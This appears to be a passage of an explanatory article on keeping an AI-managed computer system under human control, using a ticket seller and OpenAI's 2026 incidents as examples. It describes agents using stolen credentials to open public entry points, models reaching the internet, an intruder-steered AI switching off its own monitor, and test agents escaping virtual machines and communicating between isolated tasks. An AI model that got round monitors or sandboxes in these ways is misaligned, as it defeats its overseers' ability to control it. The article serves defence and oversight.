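A company that cannot operate without its managing AI will hesitate to suspend it, so preparing to operate manually is also a security measure. Most of the ticket seller's workloads do not need the AI from minute to minute. The control plane can restart a crashed program by a fixed rule, and nobody has to deploy new features during an emergency.

Repairs are harder because six engineers cannot match an agent that watches 400 machines, so they need a short list of services to keep running. Payments and ticket checks come first, and the timetable can be an hour out of date. The engineers also need written procedures and credentials that do not depend on the managing AI or its notes. The company could practise by suspending the AI for one day a month, so that the engineers find out before a real intrusion if, for example, they cannot restart the database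 without it.

If engineers bring in a second managing AI, it should not be given the first one's memory or credentials, and it might still share the weakness that let the intruder in. It could reasonably start with read access, diagnosing faults while engineers make the changes.

After the July incident, OpenAI paused frontier models in research jobs that could run code or use internet-connected tools. It then restored the work in stages, first reopening a more limited route for running code and then reviewing each workload separately. On August 18, a significant number of workloads were still paused. Few companies could leave production services paused for a month, which is a strong reason to divide a system into parts that engineers can check and restart one at a time.

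### Limiting a takeover in advance

Eviction is much easier if the intruder never reached most of the system. The basic measure is least privilege, giving each program only the access its job requires. OpenAI has reduced standing privileges, which an account holds even when it doesn't need them. The ticket seller's managing AI could have read access by default and, when a fault occurs, receive permission to restart a service that expires after ten minutes.

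Dividing the cluster also helps, but only if it limits what the managing AI can reach. Suppose the company splits its 400 machines into eight equal zones with separate credentials. A thief with one zone's credential can reach only 50 machines, but an intruder that steers a managing AI holding all eight credentials can still reach all 400. To prevent this, the company would have to run a separate copy of the AI in each zone, with separate memory, and require an engineer's approval for any change that crosses zones.

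Workloads should also be unable to change the network boundaries around them. On July 19, agents used stolen cloud credentials to create public entry points into OpenAI's network, potentially exposing some of its internal systems to the internet. OpenAI has since added controls to prevent this. It now isolates high-risk workloads at both the sandbox and the cluster, so that a breach of one layer does not open the other. The ticket seller's managing AI edits settings all day, so the firewall rules need to be kept where its credentials don't give it access.

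Overlapping controls helped in September because, although the network filter had a gap and the automatic shutdown failed, the monitor still raised an alert and a person could stop the run. OpenAI has since moved frontier training offline, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A company that sells tickets online cannot take its systems offline, but it can restrict outgoing connections to a short approved list.

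Changes to the AI monitor should require human approval, because an intruder that steers the managing AI could otherwise switch off its own detection by deploying an "update". Approved changes should also be released gradually, because a new monitor can cause an outage even without an attack. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage* describes a new monitoring service at OpenAI that accidentally overwhelmed the control plane in most of the company's large clusters within four minutes. A sensible minimum would be to try the change on ten machines first, and then on a busy cluster.

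All this monitoring costs money. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the model activity being monitored. A company that gave its agents only low-risk tasks, as the five countries' guidance recommends, would need less monitoring.

Security controls also weaken over time, because several individually harmless changes can together create a vulnerability within a few weeks, and an AI-managed cluster changes constantly. OpenAI therefore recommends that companies continuously use friendly agents to attack their own defences. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes what OpenAI's agents found when it did this, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. They found these flaws after OpenAI had already strengthened its defences twice, so an untested boundary at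 an ordinary company is unlikely to be secure.

Testing defences every day with a friendly attacker is risky because responders will always have an innocent explanation for an alarm, as OpenAI's responders did in June. The testing agent should therefore use its own labelled credentials and keep a log that it cannot edit. Responders should close an alarm only when that log contains the exact action that caused it.
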